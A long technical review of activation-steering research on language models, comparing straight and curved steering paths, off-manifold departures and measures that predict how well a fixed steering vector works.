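A more useful question is whether a departure affects later computation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) first checked how common departures are. They added difference-of-means vectors to activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct and compared the results with the natural activations they were meant to imitate. The steered activations differed from those natural activations more than a comparison set of natural activations did. Two other common ways of editing activations had the same effect.

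They call a departure v harmless to a computation ψ if it lies in the "behavioural null-space", which means that

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in a chosen set X

The simplest example of a change that has no effect is one along a direction that the next layer's weights multiply by zero. If a later layer uses only a feature's sign, any change that preserves the sign also has no effect, even if it creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Such changes can make up much of a steering vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models have many directions that leave the output unchanged to a first approximation. Adding one of them to a steering vector changes the activation but has almost no effect on the output, at least when the addition is small.

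On a circle, whether a departure is harmless depends on X. If the model reads the day from the angle, moving a Wednesday activation straight outwards doesn't change its day, but the outward direction differs for each day. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector leaves a Wednesday activation as a Wednesday but turns a Friday into a Thursday. As far as the day is concerned, adding this vector is therefore harmless if X contains only Wednesdays, but not if X contains the whole week.

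Harmful departures, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activate a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a small circuit of three units that classifies an input as A when their total output is above zero. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and members of class B activate none. Adding the difference of means to one member of class B activates only the third unit, which no natural input does. The circuit now classifies that input as A, so the intervention looks successful, but it doesn't show how the circuit normally recognises A.

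The example is not entirely clear-cut. The same vector moves the other member of class B into class A through the first unit, which is a normal route. Grant and colleagues propose projecting the steered activation back onto the region between the natural members of A. The effect then disappears, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused it. But both steered activations project onto the average of class A, which the circuit does not recognise as A, so the projection removes the normal success along with the abnormal one.

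Leaving the manifold can also cause "dormant" changes, which appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the circuit classifies the steered activation as A while a separate context signal is below 0.75, and as a third class, C, above that. Natural inputs don't switch to C until the signal passes 1.25. This is probably the more serious risk for someone who only wants to control a model's output, since a steering vector could pass every test and then fail on an untested prompt.

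### Testing whether a departure matters

Grant and colleagues propose a test that works as follows:

1. Find the natural activations of the intended class that are nearest to the steered one.
2. Fit a flat surface to these neighbours with principal components, and project the steered activation onto it.
3. Take the difference between the steered activation and its projection as the departure v.
4. Add v to a range of natural activations and record the largest change in the output.
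5. Call v harmless if that change stays below a chosen tolerance.

The test is an approximation. It can miss dormant changes because no evaluation set contains every context, and it assumes that only departures in the null-space are harmless. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. If steering activates a hidden pathway, that undermines a claim about how the model normally works, but not a claim that the vector can control the model's output.

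Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this method on cases where they knew the answer. They planted hidden pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to check whether a successful intervention had depended on them. The models chose "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet".

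Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to whether a success depended on a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each measure by how often it ranked a success that depended on one above a success that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, which means the successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations. A likely reason is that a small push can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the normal route often needs a larger one. The test by Grant and colleagues scored between 0.23 and 0.87, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

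Liu and Chen instead examine what happens after the intervention. They rerun the model while holding each later feed-forward neuron within its range on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

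Liu and Chen then applied the method to the original models, which had no planted pathways. One of the interventions they tested was ordinary additive steering at a single token, using difference-of-means vectors and coefficients up to 5. At most 0.2% of its successes depended substantially on neurons outside their natural range. Vectors trained by gradient descent may be riskier. When Liu and Chen planted detectable pathways before training such vectors, 81% to 100% of the vectors' successes on the pronoun task went through those pathways.

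The low figure for additive steering is only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the harmful successes that involved out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations. The experiment also covered only pushes that produced the intended word, at one position in a short sentence, so a push could have counted as a success even if it made the model write nonsense for the next hundred tokens.

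## Experiments that compare straight and curved paths between known values

Weekdays, months, letters and ages have a known order, so researchers can fit the feature's curve, then compare a path along it with a straight path between the same two values. These comparisons are the most direct tests of whether leaving the curve changes a model's output. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* reports the largest set of them, and the curved path did better on every task. It is less clear how much of that advantage comes from the curve itself, and there was almost no difference in a later rerun under different conditions.

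### Two routes from Tuesday to Friday

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short addition questions, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They used 49 questions about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters and 909 about working out Bob's age from Alice's. They recorded the activation at the last token of each question at layer 28, which is late enough that the model's answer is largely determined. They then averaged the activations for each correct answer to get its centroid. The Wednesday centroid, for example, averages the activations for "two days after Monday", "three days after Sunday" and five other questions.

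The fitted curve passes through these centroids in the space of the first 64 principal components. Each point on it has a coordinate u, its position along the curve, and manifold steering interpolates that coordinate:

curved path at t = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the coordinates of the two chosen values, t runs from 0 to 1, and s turns a coordinate back into an activation. The straight path interpolates directly between the two centroids. For each of the 50 points on a path, the team ran the model on the same 16 questions, replaced the last token's activation with that point, and averaged the 16 output distributions. They repeated this for up to 50 pairs of values per task.

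### Scoring the outputs

To judge whether a steered output looked natural, Wurgaft's team fitted a second curve, this time to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Averaging the lists for questions with the same answer gives seven points. The points also form a loop, because the model puts most of its probability on the correct day and most of the rest on the days next to it. A spline through the seven points gives the curve of natural outputs.

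The score for a path adds up, over its 50 points, the distance from the steered output to the nearest point on this output curve. The distance between two outputs p and q is the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

Identical outputs have a distance of 0, and the distance grows as they overlap less. Suppose steering makes the model split its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output is almost entirely Monday. The sum is then about √0.5, or 0.71, and the distance is 0.35. An even split between Tuesday and Wednesday would have a very small distance, because the output curve runs from one to the other. But that stretch of the curve is interpolated, so "natural" here partly means "a blend of neighbouring values".

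| Task | Possible answers | Curved path | Straight path | Straight ÷ curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 12 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 24 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 91 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The ratio is similar on all four tasks, but the scores vary widely. The weekday score of 0.93 is less than a path would get if three of its 50 points had the even Monday–Thursday split and the rest were perfect. On ages, the straight path scored 13.49, or 0.27 per point, so its average output was nearly as far from a natural one as that split. The curved path also departed from natural outputs on ages, by about 0.10 per point.

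### Jumps between values and leaks to other tokens

Along the curved path, probability moved steadily from each value to the next. Along the straight path, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". The geometry of a chord alone explains some of this. The score barely reflects the jumps because it measures only whether each output is close to some natural output. A path that stayed on Monday and then switched at once to Thursday would score almost as well as one that passed through Tuesday and Wednesday.

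Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single value of the feature. This would not happen if the model's output depended only on the angle of the activation. A plausible explanation is that activations deep inside the curve only weakly encode that the answer is a weekday at all, which would fit the idea that the radius represents the strength of the feature.

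In the test by Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B's answer followed the angle even when the activation was off the circle. This may not conflict with the Llama result, because the test recorded only which day the model favoured and could have missed a loss of probability to other tokens. They also intervened at layer 5, with most of the model still to run, while an edit at layer 28 of Llama leaves only about three layers. Later layers might correct a wrong radius or make its effects worse, and neither experiment measured which.

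### Whether the curve deserves the credit

In Wurgaft's experiment, the straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Keeping the rest might make outputs more natural regardless of the path's shape.

This is probably not the main explanation. The 49 weekday questions can differ in at most 48 independent directions, so 64 components capture all the variation between them. The part left over is the same for every question, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. The same is true of the 48 letter questions. Both methods therefore replace everything that varies on these two tasks, yet the curved path's advantage is about as large as on months and ages.

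The curved path from Tuesday to Friday may make the model answer "Wednesday" and "Thursday" because it passes through the centroids for those days, rather than because it is smooth. The straight path uses only the two centroids at its ends. A chain of straight segments from each centroid to the next would also pass through the centroids in between, and on an ideal weekday circle it would stay at least 0.90r from the center. Comparing this chain with the spline would show whether the smooth curve matters or whether knowing the values in between is enough. Wurgaft's team did not include this comparison. For ages, whose centroids are only a year apart, the chain and the spline would probably be almost the same path.

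### From outputs back to activations

The team also ran the experiment in reverse. They picked 20 output distributions along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce them. The search adjusted a path with ten control points within the first 32 principal components. It started from the straight line between two centroids and used no information about the fitted activation curve.

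The paths the search found bent towards that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the match with an R² that would be 1 if every point lay on the curve. The values for these paths, with those for the straight line in parentheses, were 0.77 (0.42) for weekdays, 0.75 (0.32) for months, 0.78 (0.23) for letters and 0.47 (0.24) for ages. This is better evidence for the curve than the forward test, because the search could have stayed near the straight line if activations there had given the right outputs.

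Activations off the curve may also give natural outputs. On months, letters and ages, the search included a small penalty to keep the norm close to a value interpolated between the two ends. Without it, the search could drift towards a "high-norm shortcut", which implies that some activations far from the curve also come close to the target outputs. The penalty also slightly favours a bent path, because the middle of a straight line has a lower norm than the interpolated value. The weekday search reached 0.77 even without the penalty.

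Even without any intervention, distance along the activation curve also tracks distance along the output curve better than straight-line distance does. Across pairs of values, the distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distance between the activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. For ages especially, two activations can be fairly close in a straight line and still lead to very different answers.

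### Grids learned from a prompt and a car in a video

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested a structure that Llama could only have learned from the prompt, unlike weekdays and ages, which models learn about from training text. Using a task from earlier work by Park and colleagues, they assigned unrelated words such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. They then gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. After enough steps, the model's activations for these words lie on a dome-like surface, arranged roughly as they are on the grid. The researchers fitted a smooth sheet through the 25 centroids, using the true grid positions as coordinates.

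Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving in the other direction did the reverse. Straight paths jumped from one end to the other. A 9 × 9 grid wrapped into a cylinder gave the same pattern. The experiment did not test the natural additive equivalent, a single vector for "one square up", because its straight paths always ran between two particular squares.

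The video experiment used a small recurrent network trained to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a control problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley. The activations trace a curve as the car's position changes. This curve nearly closes on itself because the network gives similar activations to two distinctive views, the car at the left wall and the car at the goal. Straight-line distance between activations therefore had almost no correlation (0.06) with distance along the output curve.

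When the researchers moved the activation along the curve between two positions, the predicted frames showed the car driving smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, the car blurred and then appeared at its destination. These frames are the best evidence from this experiment. The position probabilities are weaker evidence because the researchers calculated them from the activation's distance to points on the fitted curve. An activation that leaves the curve will therefore score badly almost by construction, and a search for natural scores will lead back to the curve.

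### What the paths leave out

All of these paths start and end at class averages, whereas additive steering starts from the activation the prompt produced and keeps the contextual information in it. The experiments therefore did not test the larger radii that a fixed vector can produce.

The output was also a single token. A model can give an odd distribution over weekdays and still write fluent text, or give a normal distribution and write incoherent text. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest in their discussion that linear steering is brittle and incoherent because it assumes a flat geometry. Their experiments support this for jumps between known values, but the researchers did not measure fluency or vary a steering coefficient.

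They acknowledge several of these limits. In their tasks, the values of the concept are also the possible answers, so the concept's shape is visible in the outputs. The shape may not be visible for refusal, sycophancy or persuasion, and they consider it an open question whether curves are even the right description of those concepts. To fit the splines, they had to know how the values relate to one another. Every experiment changed the answer itself, while many uses of steering would need to change a quantity that the model computes before it reaches an answer.

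Most of the language experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, but one demonstration used layer 70 of Llama 3.1 70B and weekday questions with additions of up to 20 days. Larger additions made the model less certain, and the centroids formed a stack of circles, one for each range of additions. Moving around a circle kept the days in order at that circle's level of uncertainty. The curve can therefore be one slice of a larger surface, and a loop fitted to seven centroids averages over the rest.

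### Adding a vector to a bell curve

One experiment, in *The Shape of Beliefs*, does add a vector to natural activations. It uses Llama 3.2 1B, which has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999. The prompt is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match the distribution that generated the list. The researchers can therefore read the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output.

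Sarfati and colleagues collected last-layer activations for bell curves with means between 300 and 700 and a width of 100. These activations lie on a curve. To move the mean from 300 to 500, the team subtracted the average activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference to each activation for 300. The steered outputs reached a mean of 500 but became much wider than the intended bell curve. Moving the activations along a spline through the averages also brought the mean to 500 and kept the width close to 100.

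This result is less inevitable than it may appear. Under a bell curve with mean μ and width σ, the log probability of a number x is

−(x − μ)²/(2σ²) + constant

Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives the same expression for a mean of 500, with the width unchanged. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and a matrix multiplication separate the activation from the log probabilities. If the model's outputs were exact bell curves, the halfway activation should therefore have given roughly the right answer. The widening probably occurs because the real outputs are not exact bell curves. For example, 700 is four widths away from 300, and the model's probabilities may fall off less steeply that far out than a bell curve does. The curvature would then come from how this model represents the distributions, since bell curves of equal width do not require it.

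The model also produces wide outputs without steering. In another experiment, the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its output became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A straight push takes the activation off the curve for width 100, and the resulting output resembles, at least in width, the model's output when the numbers in its prompt conflict. It would be worth checking whether the activations are also similar in the two cases.

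Sarfati's team also steered along probe directions. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from an activation. Theirs learned one vector for each of nine means and identified the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But adding multiples of the vector for 700 minus the vector for 300 pushed the outputs away from the intended bell curves. The team then changed the direction gradually as the mean rose, using a weighted combination of the nine vectors at each stage. This kept the width of the bell curves steady between means of about 300 and 500, but not beyond.

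A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of neighbouring means further along the curve, which suggests why one direction is not enough. The direction that indicates "a larger mean" changes with the current mean, just as the direction of "one day later" changes with the day.

Sarfati and colleagues also tested changing the mean and the width at once. They fitted one curve for the mean at a width of 100 and another for the width at a mean of 500, then added the two changes to predict the activation for other combinations. The predictions missed the actual centroids, so a correction for width learned at one mean may not work at another, even if it follows a curve. The researchers caution that their results cover only numerical prompts and models without fine-tuning, and that continuous quantities of this kind are harder to identify in ordinary language.

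### Learning a path without labels

Fitting Wurgaft's spline requires knowing the correct answer to every prompt and deciding whether the curve closes into a loop. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues try to learn a suitable path without either requirement. They trained a small network, called an encoder, to turn each activation into a short code, and to bring the distance between two codes close to the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts. The encoder needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekdays, but not the correct answer to any prompt.

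A steering path is then the shortest route between two centroids, where a step counts as long if it changes the code a lot:

length = Σ √(‖JΔ‖² + ε‖Δ‖²)

Δ is one step along the path, J is the matrix of the code's rates of change, and ε is a small number that makes every step add to the total being minimized. The search starts with the straight line and moves the points between its ends.

The team used the same four kinds of question with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the learned path with a straight line and with their own version of Wurgaft's spline. The scores use the same distance from natural outputs, but they are not directly comparable with Wurgaft's numbers. Lower is better:

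| Task | Possible answers | Straight line | Spline | Learned path | Values in between visited: spline | Values in between visited: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 12 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 22 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 91 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The spline scored about the same as the straight line on every task. On weekdays, this is weak evidence against Wurgaft's result, because the edit barely worked, and two paths that hardly affect the answer will get similar scores whatever their shapes. Both baselines made the target day the most likely token in only 6 of 21 pairs, and a weekday was the top token at only 4% to 5% of the points along the way. Oozeer and colleagues used 21 wordings of each question, so 64 components no longer captured everything that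 differed between prompts, and both baselines left the rest of the activation unchanged.

This explanation works less well for ages. Both baselines made the target the most likely token in every sampled pair, and the spline passed through 95% of the ages in between but still scored slightly worse than the straight line. So the advantage that Wurgaft's team found may depend on the prompts and on how much of the activation the edit replaces.

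The learned path had the opposite problem because it replaced the whole activation. On weekdays, it ended with a probability of 0.20 on the target day, compared with 0.05 for both baselines. All the paths end at the target's centroid, so this gap comes from how much of the activation each method replaces, not from the routes. Oozeer and colleagues concede that the comparison is unequal. When they restricted the encoder to the same 64 components, none of the versions they tested on weekdays and months did noticeably better than the straight line.

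The experiment lacks a control that replaces the whole activation along a straight line. Without it, the twelvefold advantage on weekdays could come from replacing more of the activation, from the learned path or from both. The team checked the encoder against an exact calculation of how each change in the activation affects the output. On weekdays, the two methods produced paths that differed on average by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. This suggests that the encoder approximates the exact calculation well, but both searches started from the same straight line, so their paths would also be similar if neither had moved far from it.

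The learned path's advantage shrank to a factor of 2.4 on months and reversed on letters and ages, where its score was worse than the better baseline's by factors of 1.5 and 2.8. Oozeer and colleagues attribute the change to the number of possible answers, and suggest that the encoder's geometry matches the model's less well as that number grows. They also argue that the baselines score well on tasks with more answers because they hardly steer. This is doubtful for ages, where both baselines reached the target every time.

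Four tasks are too few to establish that the number of answers is the cause. The two tasks with few answers are loops and the two with many are open sequences, so the shape of the feature could matter as much as its size. Testing a loop with many values, such as the minutes of an hour, would help separate these explanations. Each result also rests on a single training run of the encoder, and the paper leaves open whether better training would remove the difference.

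## Tests on abstract behaviours, where the shape of the feature is not known

Most steering vectors target traits such as rudeness, honesty or willingness to accept correction. Unlike the days of the week, these traits have no agreed sequence of values, so researchers can't fit a curve through labelled centroids as Wurgaft's team did. They can instead estimate the shape from the activations alone, or check whether a method that allows for curvature steers better than a fixed vector. Raval and colleagues tried both in *Curveball Steering* and concluded that the activation space for such traits is often curved. However, their measure of curvature mixes two units, and a fixed vector steered better on several of the traits.

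### Steering without a known curve

Curveball steering describes each activation by products of its entries as well as the entries themselves. For an activation with two entries, (x₁, x₂), a quadratic description contains x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. A straight line in this larger space generally corresponds to a curve in the original one. The method, a form of kernel principal component analysis, keeps the 20 main directions of variation in the larger space and steers in four steps:

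1. Convert the current activation into 20 coordinates.
2. Add α times a unit vector that points from the average of the neutral examples to the average of the examples with the trait.
3. Find an activation that roughly matches the new coordinates.
4. Add back the part of the original activation that the conversion lost.

The third step is approximate because most points in the larger space match no activation. How Raval's team carried out this step affects how much their first experiment shows.

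### Spheres of different sizes

That experiment used artificial data. The team placed two classes of points on separate patches of a sphere, added a little noise and projected the points into 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10 divided by a curvature setting, which they varied between 0.1 and 20. For each setting, they tried values of α from 0 to 20 and measured how far the steered points were from their nearest neighbours in the data and from the centroid of the target class.

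Straight steering and Curveball steering performed similarly below a setting of 2. Beyond about 8, straight steering pushed points far from the data, while Curveball steering kept them close. Above 10, Curveball steering deviated about a third as much as straight steering. Curveball steering also matched or beat straight steering on distance to the target centroid in 72.9% of the conditions.

This agrees with the geometry of a circle, but a higher setting makes the sphere smaller as well as more curved. The radius shrinks by a factor of 200 between the lowest and highest settings, while the range of α stays the same. A push of fixed length would also overshoot a flat patch that shrank this much, and the experiment counts overshooting as deviation from the data.

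Curveball steering also had an advantage that doesn't depend on curvature. It turned the steered coordinates back into a point by taking a weighted average of the training points, which can never leave the region those points enclose, however large α is. Adding back the lost part can move the point out of that region, but the lost part doesn't grow with α, whereas a straight push moves the point farther as α grows. The averaging would also protect Curveball steering on flat data, so the threefold difference doesn't cleanly measure the effect of curvature. Repeating the test on flat patches that shrink at the same rate would show how much of the difference remains without curvature.

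### A distance ratio in mixed units

Raval's team looked for curvature in real activations by comparing the length of the shortest path between two activations along the surface where the data lie with a straight-line distance. On a flat surface, the ratio of the two should be 1. The team estimated the surface with variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then decode it. They sampled 500 pairs of activations for each of four behaviours: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility. Many ratios were well above 1, and the distributions differed between behaviours.

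The ratio doesn't measure bending alone, because the team measured the path after decoding, in the units of the activations, but measured the straight line between the codes. Suppose the activations lie on a flat plane and the decoder multiplies each code by 5. Two codes that are 1 apart then decode to activations that are 5 apart, so the ratio is 5 with no curvature. If the decoder stretches one axis by 5 and the other by 2, the ratio ranges from 2 to 5 depending on the pair, and the plane is still flat. So neither a high ratio nor a wide spread of ratios shows that the surface bends. A difference between two behaviours could simply mean that one set of activations is more spread out.

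Real circles also give quite small ratios when both distances are between activations. For two points an angle θ apart, the ratio of arc to chord is

(θ/2) / sin(θ/2)

with θ in radians. That is 1.03 for neighbouring weekdays on an ideal circle, 1.38 for days three apart and at most 1.57, for opposite points. Ratios much larger than this would require a far more contorted shape than a circle, or a difference in units.

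The straight-line distance between codes also depends on the particular autoencoder. *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* (Syrota, Zainchkovskyy et al., 2025) shows that these distances can change substantially when the same model is retrained on the same data. It also proves that distances along the decoded surface do not change if the two trained models describe the same distribution and meet some technical conditions. The numerator of the Curveball ratio, a distance along the surface, can therefore be stable across training runs, while the denominator, a straight-line distance, can vary between them.

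Using several autoencoders doesn't clearly solve this. Raval and colleagues trained each autoencoder independently and averaged the autoencoders' distance measures at each code. If each has its own encoder, as the paper's appendix describes, the same code can stand for different activations in different autoencoders. The average then combines measurements from different parts of the activation space, a case that the proof by Syrota and colleagues doesn't cover.

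The ensemble also lengthens paths where the decoders disagree, which they tend to do where data is sparse. A gap between two flat clusters can therefore raise the ratio too. Activations from two-choice questions may well form such clusters, such as one for each answer letter.

### Eight traits in two small models

The steering tests used layer 10 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and layer 22 of Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct, a Microsoft model with about 4 billion parameters. The team generated about 2,000 to 4,900 examples for each of eight traits, four of them behaviours and four of them tones. For the behaviours, the model chose between two answers, and the score is the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the behaviour. For the tones, another language model rated free-form answers from 0 to 100, and the score is the increase in that rating.

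| Trait | Llama: Curveball | Llama: fixed vector | Phi: Curveball | Phi: fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

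Curveball steering scored higher in ten of the 16 comparisons and the fixed vector in five, with one tie. Curveball's advantage was clearest on the two-choice questions, where it scored higher in seven of eight. On the tones, the fixed vector was much better in Llama, with an average increase of 49 points against 28 for Curveball. In Phi, Curveball's average was higher, at 91 against 80.

The more effective method for a trait often differed between the two models. Rudeness increased far more with the fixed vector in Llama but more with Curveball steering in Phi. On corrigibility, the fixed vector did slightly better in Llama, but Curveball had its largest advantage in Phi. The two models may store these traits in different shapes, but supporting that explanation would require measuring the shapes separately in each model. The team measured distance ratios only for the four behaviours, so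 it is unclear whether the tones that gained little are flatter.

Phi's 93.4-point gain on corrigibility is surprisingly large, and it is possible only if the unsteered model gave the corrigible answer a probability of 6.6% or less. Either Phi put nearly all its probability on the other answer, or it put little on either one, perhaps because it would have started its reply with a different word. In the second case, some of the gain could come from getting the model to answer in the expected format.

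The fixed vector also barely changed Phi's choices on any of the four behaviours, although it worked well on the tones at the same layer. Too few examples is unlikely to be the reason, since averaging over thousands of them leaves little noise in the vector. The range of coefficients could be part of the reason. In Curveball steering, α measures a distance in the larger space, whereas for the fixed vector it measures a distance between activations, so the same range can steer weakly with one method and strongly with the other. The scores also don't measure fluency, so a setting that maximises the rudeness rating could still make the text worse in other ways.

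To investigate the difference in Llama, Raval and colleagues split the activations without the trait into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These local vectors differed considerably from the global one, as they would on a curved surface. But separate topics in the training data could also produce clusters with different vectors. Even for a straight feature, the local vectors would differ somewhat, because clustering groups activations with similar random deviations, and subtracting the cluster's average carries those deviations into its vector.

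They also found that Curveball steering pushes some activations further than others. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the three traits with the largest gains in Llama, the size of the push correlated with the distance between an activation and its counterpart with the trait, at 0.54, 0.43 and 0.38. The correlation was between 0 and 0.14 for the four tones and −0.42 for corrigibility. Much of the benefit may therefore come from adjusting the strength of the push to the starting point. A straight method could also do this by choosing α separately for each activation, but the team did not test one that did.

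A closer control would be the Curveball procedure without the products of entries. It would use the same number of coordinates, the same kind of conversion back and the same treatment of the lost part, so any remaining difference would come from the curved description.

### Curvature of the loss

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, also explain steering failures by curvature, but they mean the curvature of a loss. Their loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the steered model begins its answer with a chosen word, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They call the matrix of this loss's second derivatives with respect to the steering vector the steering Hessian. A direction is "sharp" if the loss curves steeply along it, so the effect of steering along it can change quickly with the size of the step.

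A highly curved loss is not evidence that a trait lies on a curve, because a straight feature can also produce one. Suppose a trait lies along a line, and the probability of the target word at position x is 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). The second derivative of the loss at x = 0 is k²/4, which is 0.25 for k = 1 and 25 for k = 10, while the feature curvature κ is zero in both cases. Conversely, a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, but moving around it doesn't change the loss if the output is the same everywhere on it.

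The experiments covered sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, at three layers each, for a total of 36 conditions. Azizi's team took a difference-of-means vector, kept only its component along the 15 sharpest directions and rescaled it to the original length. Steering with the resulting vector produced the opposite of the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. For refusal in Llama, it did so on 100% of inputs at all three layers.

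These rates have to be compared with a baseline. The team counted an input as reversed whenever the steered model gave the unwanted word a higher probability than the target word, even if the model already preferred the unwanted word before steering. Vectors built from random directions had rates of 60% to 86% in most conditions. The sharp part exceeded 86% in 17 of the 36 conditions, so it was clearly worse than a typical random direction in about half of them.

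Removing the sharp part gave stronger results. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original. Yet the cleaned vector did better in all 25 conditions that tested longer answers, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal. At layer 10 of Qwen, the standard vector for increasing refusals reduced the refusal rate on harmful requests from 78% to 44%, while the cleaned one raised it to 98%.

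The cleaned vector is still a single vector added to every activation, so this improvement did not require following a curve. The team built each original vector from only 20 pairs of examples, and much of what they removed may have been noise that happened to fall along sensitive directions. Building the vectors from more pairs would help test this.

Some of the removed part might also have pushed activations into regions where natural activations are rare. Azizi and colleagues checked whether sharp directions are just the directions along which activations vary most. In one Qwen condition, they compared the 15 sharpest directions with the 15 main components of activations from Wikipedia text. The overlap was 0.077 on a scale where 1 means identical, about the same as for two random sets of directions. This suggests that sharpness and ordinary variation are different properties, at least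 in that case, but it does not establish whether the sharp directions lead away from natural activations.

### Which behaviours respond to a fixed vector

Some properties of the activations predict whether a fixed vector will work. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. A vector worked more reliably when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were better separated along the vector. Braun infers that unreliable behaviours have nonlinear representations that a single direction can't approximate well.

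A curved feature can make the differences point in different directions. For example, going from each weekday to the next gives seven steps in different directions, which sum to zero. But noise around a straight feature also makes the differences less aligned. If each difference consists of a shared vector of length 1 plus random variation of length 3 at right angles to it, its cosine similarity to the shared vector is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't distinguish a curved feature from a weak signal, and Braun did not measure the shape of the features directly.

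Braun also found that seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This could happen without the behaviour lying on a curve, if the vectors share a useful part and differ mainly in directions that hardly affect the output.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared simple measures of separation with two geometric ones. They used 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined steerability as the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer as the coefficient rises. Their best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio:

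SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of one class + total variance of the other)

where μ is the difference between the class averages. The ratio is high when the averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with steerability, by model | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Separation of the averages relative to scatter | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
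| Alignment | Agreement of individual differences with μ | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the two clouds with a flat boundary | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many dimensions the differences occupy | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The simple measures beat both geometric ones in every model. The signal-to-noise ratio had the highest correlation in five of the six models, and alignment was slightly ahead in the sixth. Alignment was slightly ahead in all six when the researchers compared only the order of the datasets and layers. Higher intrinsic dimension went with better steering on the safety datasets but worse steering on the persona datasets.

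The signal-to-noise ratio's correlation may be slightly inflated by the length of μ. Bhattarai and Alhanai did not rescale μ to a standard length before steering, so a longer μ moves activations further at the same coefficient, and it also raises the ratio. Length can't easily explain the whole correlation, since alignment ignores length and did nearly as well.

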